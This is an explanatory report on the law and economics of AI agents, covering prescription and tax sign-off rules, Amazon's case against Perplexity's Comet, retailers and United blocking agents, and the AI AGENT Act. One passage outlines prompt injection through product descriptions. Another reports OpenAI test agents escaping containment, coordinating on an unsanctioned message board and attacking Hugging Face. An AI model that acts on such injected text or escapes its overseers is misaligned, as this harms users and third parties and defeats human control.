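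The quick review is worth $12 only if it catches enough mistakes. If the software makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 renewals and doctors catch half of these mistakes, it takes 2,000 reviews, or $24,000, to prevent one. That would be money well spent if the typical mistake caused a fatal bleed, but not if it only meant that the patient had to phone the pharmacy.

A sign-off requirement also protects doctors' income less than it appears to. One doctor can do 20 quick reviews an hour but only four full renewals, so reviews would take a fifth of the time for the same number of patients. To keep the work, the profession would also have to win a minimum review time or a limit on how many renewals one doctor can sign.

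A performance test costs the same however many patients use the software, which favours large developers. In the example, the test costs less per renewal than the quick review only above about 167,000 renewals a year. A small developer might therefore prefer to pay doctors for signatures, while a large one might lobby for a difficult test that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

### How accurate are the agents and the professionals?

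The newest evidence on diagnosis favours AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The study gave simulated cases to Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and to generalist physicians. Both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

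Simulated patients don't leave out embarrassing details or faint, and the study involved no physical examinations. Still, the gap in accuracy makes it hard to defend a sign-off requirement on the assumption that the human is more accurate. A physician who overruled the system every time they disagreed would lower accuracy on the emergency cases from 80% to 47%. A reviewer has to know when to defer to the system, and the comparison between AI alone and physicians alone didn't measure that skill.

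Renewing prescriptions is a different task, and the evidence for using AI there is much weaker. In Doctronic's own study, its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a treatment plan in line with theirs in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The study measured agreement with clinicians, who can be wrong, and an urgent-care visit has little in common with deciding whether a blood thinner is still safe.

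Utah's clean record doesn't settle the question either, because a clinician approved every renewal. The 250 patients in the original plan would also have been too few to detect rare dangers. If the AI made a serious mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be about 78% (0.999^250). It takes roughly 3,000 renewals without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The state would learn more by publishing how often clinicians overruled the AI and, where possible, whether they were right to. Anderson thinks the whole field lacks this kind of evidence. *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reports his view that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy.

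In July 2025, the tax software company Column Tax released TaxCalcBench, a benchmark that gave AI models all the information they needed to complete 51 fairly simple federal returns. The best model got fewer than a third of them exactly right. Models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what they can do in December 2026. The benchmark also made the models do the calculations themselves, while an agent can use ordinary tax software. The harder problem for an agent is knowing what to ask, such as where the waiter's child slept for most of the year.

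Human preparers have not set a high standard. In 2014, Government Accountability Office investigators posed as customers at 19 branches of tax preparation chains, and only two preparers calculated the right refund. The sample was too small to establish a national error rate, and the investigators chose cases with common pitfalls. A performance test for AI tax agents would be easier to write than one for doctors, because most simple returns have a single right answer. The IRS already tests tax software on a few sample returns and could expand the test to a few thousand.

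Most of the harms the IRS cites in its alert come from legal work. Courts have fined lawyers, removed them from cases and referred them for discipline over filings with AI-invented citations. The alert also mentions Deloitte Australia, which refunded part of its fee for a government report containing invented quotations. These cases are good evidence that AI output needs checking. They are also failures of human sign-off, because a qualified professional was responsible for each document and sent it out anyway. The sign-off did at least give the courts and the client someone to hold responsible.

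## Whether a website may refuse a customer's agent

A personal agent can buy a toaster without a licence or a professional's signature, but it needs access to a shop's website, and many shops would rather keep it out. In August 2026 an American appeals court weakened one of the legal threats these shops had relied on, at least against some kinds of agent.

### The tools a website has

A site's terms of use are a contract with its customers, and they can forbid customers from using software to act for them. eBay's rules, for instance, ban unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). If a customer breaks the terms, the site can close the account or, in principle, sue. The terms are harder to enforce against the agent's developer, which may never have agreed to them.

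A site can also ask automated visitors to stay away by listing their names in a file called robots.txt. By November 2025, Amazon's file had rules against several companies' crawlers, including one that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information (Modern Retail, *The Amazon Effect*, 2025). But visitors can ignore the file, and a site can't list a visitor that has no name. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that this made the file useless against Meta's Muse.

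Technical blocks, such as the puzzles on tax websites, are stronger, but they can also stop welcome visitors. Walmart's checks hindered Muse even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners, and Walmart said it hadn't created them to block the agent. A site can instead charge for access, as Yelp does by admitting only agents that pay for its data licensing programme.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, appeals to site owners because it can apply to a developer who never agreed to a contract. An owner has to show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so a threat to invoke it is more frightening than a threat to sue for breach of contract.

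Courts have been narrowing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for years, as the law firm Ropes & Gray describes. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to look at information on a computer don't violate the CFAA by doing so for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting data from public web pages isn't access without authorisation. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A website that loses a CFAA claim can therefore still win a claim for breach of its user agreement.

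### Amazon's complaint about Comet

The leading case on AI agents, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, concerns Comet, a web browser that the startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Smith (2026), when a user asks for a toaster on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser requests each page from Amazon.

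Amazon and Perplexity had already quarrelled about an earlier product. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, October 2025) that Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which made returns difficult. By Amazon's account, Perplexity agreed in late 2024 to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. Amazon found Comet in its store in August 2025 and put up a barrier on the 19th. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

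Amazon wants agents to carry a label that identifies them, and it accuses Perplexity of passing Comet off as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed Comet's label. Perplexity had a strong incentive not to identify the Assistant, because Amazon could have blocked it once it was identified. Amazon sued in November 2025 and compared Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)).

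Amazon's complaints covered security, the shopping experience and advertising. On security, Kaba pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that researchers had tricked Comet into helping with phishing and data theft. Perplexity replied that login details stay on customers' own devices.

Amazon argued that a shopping agent might miss the best price or delivery option, or fail to offer the customer the choice of adding an item to a delivery already on its way. This is a fair criticism of the product but an odd reason to ban it, because a dissatisfied customer can stop using the agent. Perplexity argued that "Amazon should love" a tool that makes buying easier, as CX Dive reports.

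Advertising gives Amazon a more obvious reason to dislike customers' agents. In its complaint, Amazon describes a fairly modest harm, saying it must filter out agents' visits before billing advertisers, who pay to reach people. In its appeal, Perplexity claimed that Amazon's real motive was to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

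### How much Amazon earns from people looking at pages

PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $56 billion a year. That is about $14 billion a quarter, or roughly 8% of the company's $167.7 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2025.

Advertising's share of Amazon's profit is probably much larger, because an ad costs far less to deliver than a physical product. Amazon doesn't publish its profit on advertising. Amazon (2026) reports operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, up 43%, which implies about $19.2 billion a year earlier. If 30% of the $14 billion in advertising revenue were profit, advertising would have supplied 22% of operating income in that earlier quarter. If half were profit, it would have supplied 36%.

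Some of those ads run outside the store, such as in films, and agents don't affect them. Agents also account for only a tiny share of Amazon's sales today. But if they did 5% of the shopping and advertisers refused to pay for their visits, Amazon could lose up to $2.8 billion a year, about 740 times what Intuit spends on federal lobbying. The market research firm EMARKETER points out that Amazon would also learn less about its customers, which would make its remaining ads harder to target.

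### The March injunction

Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it had Facebook users, with their agreement, invite their friends through Facebook's messages. Facebook told Power by letter to stop, Power carried on, and the court held that it had broken the CFAA. A site could therefore cancel a permission that its customer had given.

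On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied the same reasoning to Comet. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. At the hearing, however, she had called the case close. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data its agents collected there (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*).

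Her order relied on Amazon's having passed the $5,000 loss threshold, which it did partly by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet. If such costs count, almost any company can meet the threshold by trying hard enough to keep an agent out. The appeals court later decided the case on other grounds and left this point open.

The order never took full effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it eight days later (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), calls the order a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

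### Who enters the shop?

The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on 4 August. It did not decide whether Amazon could cancel a customer's permission, because it concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Judge Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or company. The Assistant is neither, so the court asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. According to the Supreme Court, access means entering a computer system. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions. In the court's view, the user had entered Amazon's site with the help of a tool.

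Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which therefore does much more than an ordinary browser. The judges accepted that Perplexity may send the Assistant instructions but held that this wasn't enough by itself. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Comet's shopping were hacking, the customers who asked for it might be accomplices, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted that. The earlier court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's servers and had focused on whether Power had permission.

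The decision fits the law's wording quite well, but it makes the result depend on where the software runs. An agent running on a developer's computers could buy the same toaster with the same password and still might break the CFAA. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, concludes that developers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit. Grok Bot, which gives each agent its own virtual computer, may therefore be in a weaker legal position than Comet, although a shop has little obvious reason to care which machine sent the order.

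The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm, partly because customers might not blame Amazon for mistakes made by the Assistant they had chosen. Only one of the security risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. They wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

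Outside groups supported both sides. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) supported Perplexity on behalf of digital rights groups and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The court took its description of how Comet works from that brief. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute opposed Amazon's reading of the law, arguing that it would discourage journalists and researchers who use software to collect data from websites (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*). These groups had little to gain from Comet's sales, so in Yandle's terms they were the Baptists and Perplexity was the bootlegger. The National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and the News/Media Alliance, whose members run many of the sites that agents visit, also filed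 briefs.

### What remains to be tried

Judge Smith said that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling covers only this product's access under the CFAA and a similar California law, based on the evidence so far. If different facts showed that Perplexity had enough control over the Assistant, Perplexity itself might count as entering the site. The judges also left open whether Perplexity had committed some other civil wrong, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

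Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*) and warning that site owners would lose control over "potentially destructive AI agents" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on an account of which computers communicated with Amazon's.

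Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that a site might bring against an agent's developer. One is trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's belongings, in this case servers. A site could also claim that the developer wrongly interferes with its contracts, or invoke the copyright law against breaking digital locks. Nobody has yet tested these claims at trial against a shopping agent. Amazon's terms bind its customers most clearly, but suing them over their purchases would make little business sense.

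### Blocking continues

Amazon's loss in court did not require it to admit any agent. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that details users share go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them.

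Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta's plan to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale makes the comparison more apt. Without that charge, an agent working for one customer would be more like a friend who collects the takeaway, and few restaurants would object to the friend.

Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which lets customers in Amazon's app buy goods from other retailers' sites. This is consistent with Amazon's position as long as the agent leaves those sites when the retailers ask. Amazon has signalled that it may work with outside agents later, and has advertised for an executive experienced in "agentic commerce", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. So Amazon may be doing some of the blocking to get better terms.

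In October, Neely (2026) reported in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that the refusals had spread. The article lists Yelp's paid access, new blocks that users had encountered at Cars.com and Amtrak, and refusals by Delta and two large financial firms. Meta responded that a business that turns away a personal agent is turning away the customer who uses it.

Whether a business gains by blocking a customer's agent depends on how many of those customers return to buy from the site themselves. In an invented example, a shop makes $5 of profit on a typical sale, plus $3 from the advertisements and extras that a person sees while browsing. An agent's order brings in only the $5, so 100 such orders are worth $500. If the shop blocks the agent, each customer who returns is worth $8, so the shop gains if at least 63 of the 100 do.

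Amazon can probably count on that because its customers have memberships and saved addresses, but a small shop that sells the same toaster as ten others can't. If 80 of the 100 would return, blocking earns $640, and the shop should ask for at least $1.40 an order to let the agent in. Yelp is an extreme case because it earns most of its money from advertising and little from direct sales, so an agent that reads its reviews and leaves is nearly worthless to it without a fee.

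Refusing agents also becomes riskier as other shops accept them, because customers who can easily buy the same product elsewhere are less likely to return to a shop that turned their agent away. EMARKETER thinks the growth of agents favours Walmart, Etsy and others that have direct relationships with services such as ChatGPT.

### The security objection

A site that blocks agents only to sell more advertising won't get much sympathy, but websites have serious security reasons to be wary of agents. A shopping agent needs a customer's login and a way to pay. A company that holds those details for millions of people is an attractive target for thieves, and the shop has no control over how well that company protects them.

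Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A dishonest seller could use a product description to make an agent buy something or reveal an address. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that honest sellers will also write their pages to influence agents, and that it will be hard to distinguish advertising from interference.

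An agent that hides what it is makes both problems worse. If fraud starts to come from one company's agents, a shop that can't recognise those agents can block them only by blocking real customers too.

The strongest evidence that developers can lose control of their agents comes from July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped while it was testing advanced models in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of a follow-up investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

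No customer had sent those agents, and they got in by exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Neither terms of use nor a ban on shopping agents would have stopped them, though better containment at OpenAI might have. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the risk from a product like Comet. But it makes it harder to treat every agent as just a tool that does what its user asks, as the Ninth Circuit did with the Assistant two weeks later.

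There is less evidence against shopping agents in particular. Researchers have tricked Comet in demonstrations, but Perplexity says it has dealt with the risks that Amazon raised. Customers also fall for phishing and reuse passwords, so a shop should compare the fraud rate for agents with the rate for people. Amazon could probably calculate both if agents identified themselves, but it could then also block them all.

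A shop with real security concerns could set conditions, such as proof that the customer has consented or a spending limit above which the agent needs fresh approval. One of the four questions for spotting a protective rule is whether an agent can meet the rule by performing well, and an agent could meet these conditions that way. Amazon's position does badly on that question because Amazon asks agents to be open about what they are and to leave when told to, but has not promised to admit any agent, however safe.

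### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to make agents identify themselves and to limit the reasons for refusing them. He published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill would create a right of delegation, which would let people choose an agent to act for them on a large platform on the same terms as if they were acting themselves. The agent could shop, post or change account settings.

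Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that the senator's draft would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to provide a separate entrance for agents. She compares this requirement with a 1968 decision that made telephone companies let customers attach their own devices to the network.

The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* sets out the conditions in the June draft. An agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would evaluate the agent within 180 days and could remove providers that broke the rules. Agents would owe duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. They couldn't profit at the user's expense or pass their authority to another agent without express consent, and they would have to record their actions. Users couldn't waive these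 duties, even by accepting a developer's terms.

A platform could still refuse an agent on security grounds, but only under standards it had filed publicly. It would have to publish its reasons and give the provider about 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. The platform could charge only for use beyond a reasonable limit, such as checking a price thousands of times an hour. The bill covers only large sites, and it would bar them from charging a general entry fee like Yelp's. A platform that let its own agent in would have to offer outsiders equivalent access.

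This answers much of the security objection because the platform must give a reason that others can check. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it also creates new entry points for attackers to try. The duty of loyalty may be the hardest part to enforce. Goodman doubts that developers can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did, and an agent that accidentally misread what a user wanted may look just like one that steered a sale for profit. She also worries that the FTC has become more political since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners, which is a concern because the FTC would decide whose agents may operate.

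The bill leaves open who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and receives a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill doesn't settle whether that booking binds the user, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the developer should share the loss. It directs the FTC to develop proposals on harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, so its drafters evidently saw the gap. Sellers have the most to fear from it, since the bill would require them to accept agents' orders.

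The bill also does not address agents that work through a user's own browser, as Comet does when it shops. The June draft would let only registered agents act for users on large platforms. If regulators applied that rule to browsers, Perplexity could lose some of the freedom it won in court.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which may or may not cover agents, makes the largest platforms open some of their systems to other companies' products. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce these duties against Apple and Meta, so a right to enter through a platform's own interface may be less useful than it sounds. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 lets the competition regulator impose access duties on powerful firms it has designated, but the Act doesn't give users a general right to send an agent.

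The politics of the American bill are still unclear. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, names supporters of his bills on data centres and worker training but none for the AI AGENT Act, although it links to separate statements of support. The companies' interests are clearer. Amazon would have to admit rival agents and make its own agent serve the shopper. A startup such as Perplexity would gain a right of entry, but it would also face registration costs and legal duties that a large company can bear more easily.

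Meta has reasons both to support and to oppose S. 5051. The bill would let Muse into Amazon's store, but it would also make Facebook and Instagram admit other companies' agents. It would stop agents from using people's data for advertising, and Meta could charge businesses its planned fee only if the fee never put the seller's interests ahead of the user's. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

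## Airlines, booking sites and the fight over who may sell a ticket

Amazon can refuse agents partly because its customers have agreed to its terms. Airlines have relied on the same kind of contract for about twenty years. They first used it against companies that copied their fares or logged in on customers' behalf, and since November 2026 they have used it against AI agents. Some airlines have also been on the other side of such disputes, because they once owned the systems travel agents used to search for flights.

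### How a ticket reaches a buyer

An airline can sell a ticket on its own website or through a travel agency, which may be an office that takes bookings by phone or a booking site such as Expedia. Most agencies search a reservation system, a shared database of flights, fares and empty seats, instead of connecting to every airline separately. Three companies (Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport) run the main systems. The airline usually pays the system's operator a fee for each flight in a booking, and the operator passes part of it to the agency as a reward for using the system.

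The United States has no federal licence for selling airline tickets, though California, Florida and a few other states require sellers of travel to register. Accreditation from the Airlines Reporting Corporation, a clearing house owned by a group of airlines, matters more. Agencies generally need it to issue tickets, and the corporation handles their payments. An agency without accreditation can sell through one that has it. An AI agent can book a seat by acting as the customer on the airline's website or by buying through an accredited agency.

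Suppose Maria, who needed the hotel in Lisbon, also needs a return flight from Denver with one change each way. The ticket costs $600, including $100 in taxes. She pays the airline another $150 to check a suitcase in both directions and $60 to choose her seats. A booking site charges her $10. The airline pays the reservation system $4 for each of the four flights, and the system passes half of that to the site. These figures are invented and leave out card charges.

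| Who ends up with the money | Maria uses the booking site | Maria uses the airline's website |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authorities | $100 | $100 |
| Airline | $694 | $710 |
| Reservation system | $8 | $0 |
| Booking site | $18 | $0 |
| Total Maria pays | $820 | $810 |

The airline gains only $16 by selling to Maria directly but brings in $210 from the suitcase and the seats, so it has much more reason to worry about how she buys those. A September 2026 report by the research firm IdeaWorksCompany, summarised in PhocusWire's *United Airlines News*, found that airlines' income from extras was growing twice as fast as their overall revenue.

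The booking site's $18 is a fifth of the $90 commission it could earn on Maria's hotel. Booking sites sell flights partly to find customers who need a hotel, so a site that loses the flight search to an agent may lose the hotel booking too.

An agent could also change which airline gets the sale. Suppose a competitor offers the same trip for $690 with a suitcase and a seat included. Someone skimming a list sees $600 and $690 and clicks on the lower price. An agent that knows about the suitcase compares $810 with $690, and the airline with the lower listed price loses the sale. The consultancy Bain & Company expects agents to judge offers on total value, and clear bundles to then sell better than low headline prices. An airline can adapt by selling such bundles, or it can try to keep agents away.

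### The first screen

In the 1970s American Airlines and United Airlines began putting terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, into travel agencies. Busy travel agents tended to book from the first screen, so both airlines listed their own flights first. A competitor's better connection might be two screens further on. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

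In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated U.S. airlines, barred airline-owned reservation systems from ranking flights by which airline operated them and required the systems to charge all airlines on the same terms. United sued to overturn the rules and lost in 1985. Several smaller airlines brought an antitrust case against American and United over the systems, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 1991. Competition law alone would probably not have ended the biased displays, at least not soon.

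The rules did less to limit fees. An owner that had to charge every airline the same price could still set it high, because few airlines could risk disappearing from the screens of thousands of agencies.

The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, ended them in 2004. By then US airlines had sold their controlling stakes in the systems, which no longer seemed to have a reason to favour any airline, and travellers could compare fares online. But an independent system could still penalise an airline. In January 2011, during a contract dispute with American Airlines, which had created Sabre, Sabre made American's flights harder to find and raised the fees it charged the airline. American sued, and the companies settled the following year.

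The European Union kept its own code, which it last rewrote in 2009. The code still bars reservation systems from ranking flights by airline, and it requires an airline that owns part of a system to give competing systems the same flight information. It applies to systems that travel agencies and other professional sellers use. It probably doesn't cover an AI agent that works directly for a traveller, but it might cover a developer that buys flights through a reservation system.

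That is a significant gap, because an AI agent that books a flight without showing the alternatives can steer a traveller more completely than Apollo could. A travel agent using Apollo in 1983 could still turn to the next screen. If an AI agent's developer takes payments from airlines, the nearest equivalent of the 1984 rule would forbid the AI agent to favour whichever airline pays most, much as the duty of loyalty in the AI AGENT Act would.

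### Suitcases and seats

For years a fare normally included a checked bag, so a list of fares was a fairly good guide to what a trip would cost. American Airlines began charging for the first checked bag in 2008, and most of its large competitors followed. Booking sites could still list fares, but often couldn't show the bag fee a particular traveller would pay.

Travel sellers asked the Department of Transportation to make airlines send them bag and seat fees in a form their software could use. They also wanted to sell these extras. Airlines answered that their own websites already listed the fees, and that the government shouldn't decide how they distributed their products. Each side had a good argument that also served its financial interests. Travellers needed to know the full price, and a booking site that could show it would lose fewer customers to the airlines' own websites.

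The US Department of Transportation proposed a data-sharing rule in 2014, narrowed it in January 2017 and dropped it that December, after a change of administration. It tried again in 2022 and issued a final rule in April 2024. The rule required airlines to tell travel sellers what they charge for bags, changes and cancellations, and required both to show those fees next to the fare. The department estimated that travellers would save more than $500 million a year. Airlines sued within weeks, and in July a federal appeals court paused the rule before anyone had to comply.

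*Nocella Testimony*, United's written evidence to a Senate committee, says that the airline already gives its prices for bags and seats "directly to all third-party sites and travel agents". If so, a duty to share the fees would have required little more of United, and a well-informed AI agent can already work out the real price of a United trip without visiting United's website.

Travel sellers wanted stricter disclosure duties for airlines than for themselves. The American Society of Travel Advisors (ASTA), the main trade association for American travel agents, objected to making its members recite a list of fees to customers over the phone. The objection was sensible, since callers don't want to hear baggage fees before they have even asked about dates.

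### Lawsuits over logins and copied fares

One of the closest precedents for AI travel agents involved a company whose workers did the job by hand. Southwest Airlines used to let passengers choose their seats on board, so they wanted to be in the first boarding group. A small company called BoardFirst charged $5 to log in as the customer and get a good boarding pass. In 2007 a federal judge in Texas held that BoardFirst had broken Southwest's terms of use, even though it acted at its customers' request and with their permission. The judge declined to decide the hacking claim without more evidence.

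Contracts have also helped airlines in Europe. Ryanair, the Irish low-cost airline, sued a Dutch price-comparison site that copied its fares. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that database law didn't prevent an airline from restricting such copying by contract, even if the flight data had no legal protection of its own.

In its best-known American case, Ryanair sued Booking.com in Delaware in 2020 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Booking.com offered its customers Ryanair flights, which other companies bought for it on Ryanair's website, including in the part that requires an account. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had broken the law by inducing another company to enter that part of the site without permission. The jury put Ryanair's loss at $5,000, the minimum the law requires. In January 2025 the judge overturned the verdict because Ryanair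 hadn't proved even that much loss.

Amazon passed the same threshold in March 2026 by counting the hours its staff spent blocking Comet. The two results suggest that a CFAA case can depend more on which of the site's costs a judge counts than on what the outside software did.

Ryanair got more from refusing access than from suing. Several large booking sites stopped selling its flights in December 2023. Over the following months it made agreements with others, including Loveholidays and Kiwi.com, under which the sites show Ryanair's own prices and pass on customers' contact details, the two issues it had complained about most. However, in December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined Ryanair about €256 million for using its dominant position to obstruct travel agencies. Ryanair said it would appeal. An American airline that keeps agents out faces less risk under competition law, judging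 by the failed case over Sabre and Apollo.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026 United announced that it would stop unauthorised AI agents from acting for its customers. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, by Vasile (2026), calls this the first such move by an American airline. The ban covers booking, changes and check-in.

United put the ban in its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The new clause, as quoted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026), prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else. The definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies "whether or not" a person supervises or approves what the software does. Passengers who watch Comet fill in the booking form and then click the button themselves could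 therefore still be in breach.

The definition also mentions software that only searches for flights, although the clause prohibits booking, servicing and buying. United has separate rules for searching. Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that search engines may still index United's public pages, but an AI agent needs written permission to use the site, and AI services may not base their answers on United's data.

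Cross (2026) reports in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that United may cancel any reservation that an unauthorised agent makes or changes, so the penalty falls on the traveller. The August ruling on Comet doesn't help Maria, because it concerned hacking law and United is relying on its contract with her.

A state legislature probably couldn't create a right to use an AI agent on an airline's website. Federal law bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this law prevents states from policing fare advertisements. The right would most likely have to come from Congress or the Department of Transportation.

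### United's reasons

United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives security as its main reason for the ban. A customer who gives an agent a login exposes personal information, and the agent might buy something by mistake or spend the customer's MileagePlus miles (United's loyalty points). These risks are real, and a stolen balance of miles can be worth thousands of dollars.

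But the ban goes further than this reason justifies. It applies even if the customer approves each purchase, which is the obvious way to prevent unintended ones. It also applies "indirectly via travel agencies and aggregators", even though an agency books through its own connection and the traveller's agent doesn't need a United password. United could have let agents book flights without giving them access to miles. Its statement contains no figures on how often agents have caused harm.

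United's other reason is that a human must acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. This is a good reason to make Maria answer that question herself, but not to stop her agent from buying the ticket six weeks earlier, because United could ask her afterwards. People also check in for their spouses and employers, and an assistant back at the office has no more information about what is in the boss's suitcase than software does.

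Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) reproduces a commercial explanation of the ban from Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst at Atmosphere Research Group. He said that United doesn't want another, perhaps more powerful, intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. He added that flight searches cost airlines money and that AI agents make a lot of them.

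Cross attributes both points to Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, without quoting him. The wording is so close to Harteveldt's that the article may have credited the wrong man. Comments by Glenn Hollister, a United executive, are better evidence of what the airline's managers think. He told Aviation Week that airlines must be careful "not to give away the keys to the kingdom" as they adapt to AI, and argued that hotels had surrendered too much power to booking sites decades ago in return for quick sales.

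The cost of searches could be a problem for airlines. Suppose an agent checks a fare every hour for 30 days, making 720 searches, and each search costs the airline a tenth of a cent. The searches then cost 72 cents a trip, far less than the $16 that the airline saves on Maria's direct booking. But if only one such agent in fifty buys from that airline, the searches cost $36 per sale, which is more than the saving. These figures are also invented. An airline in that position could charge for heavy searching or limit it, and still accept the bookings.

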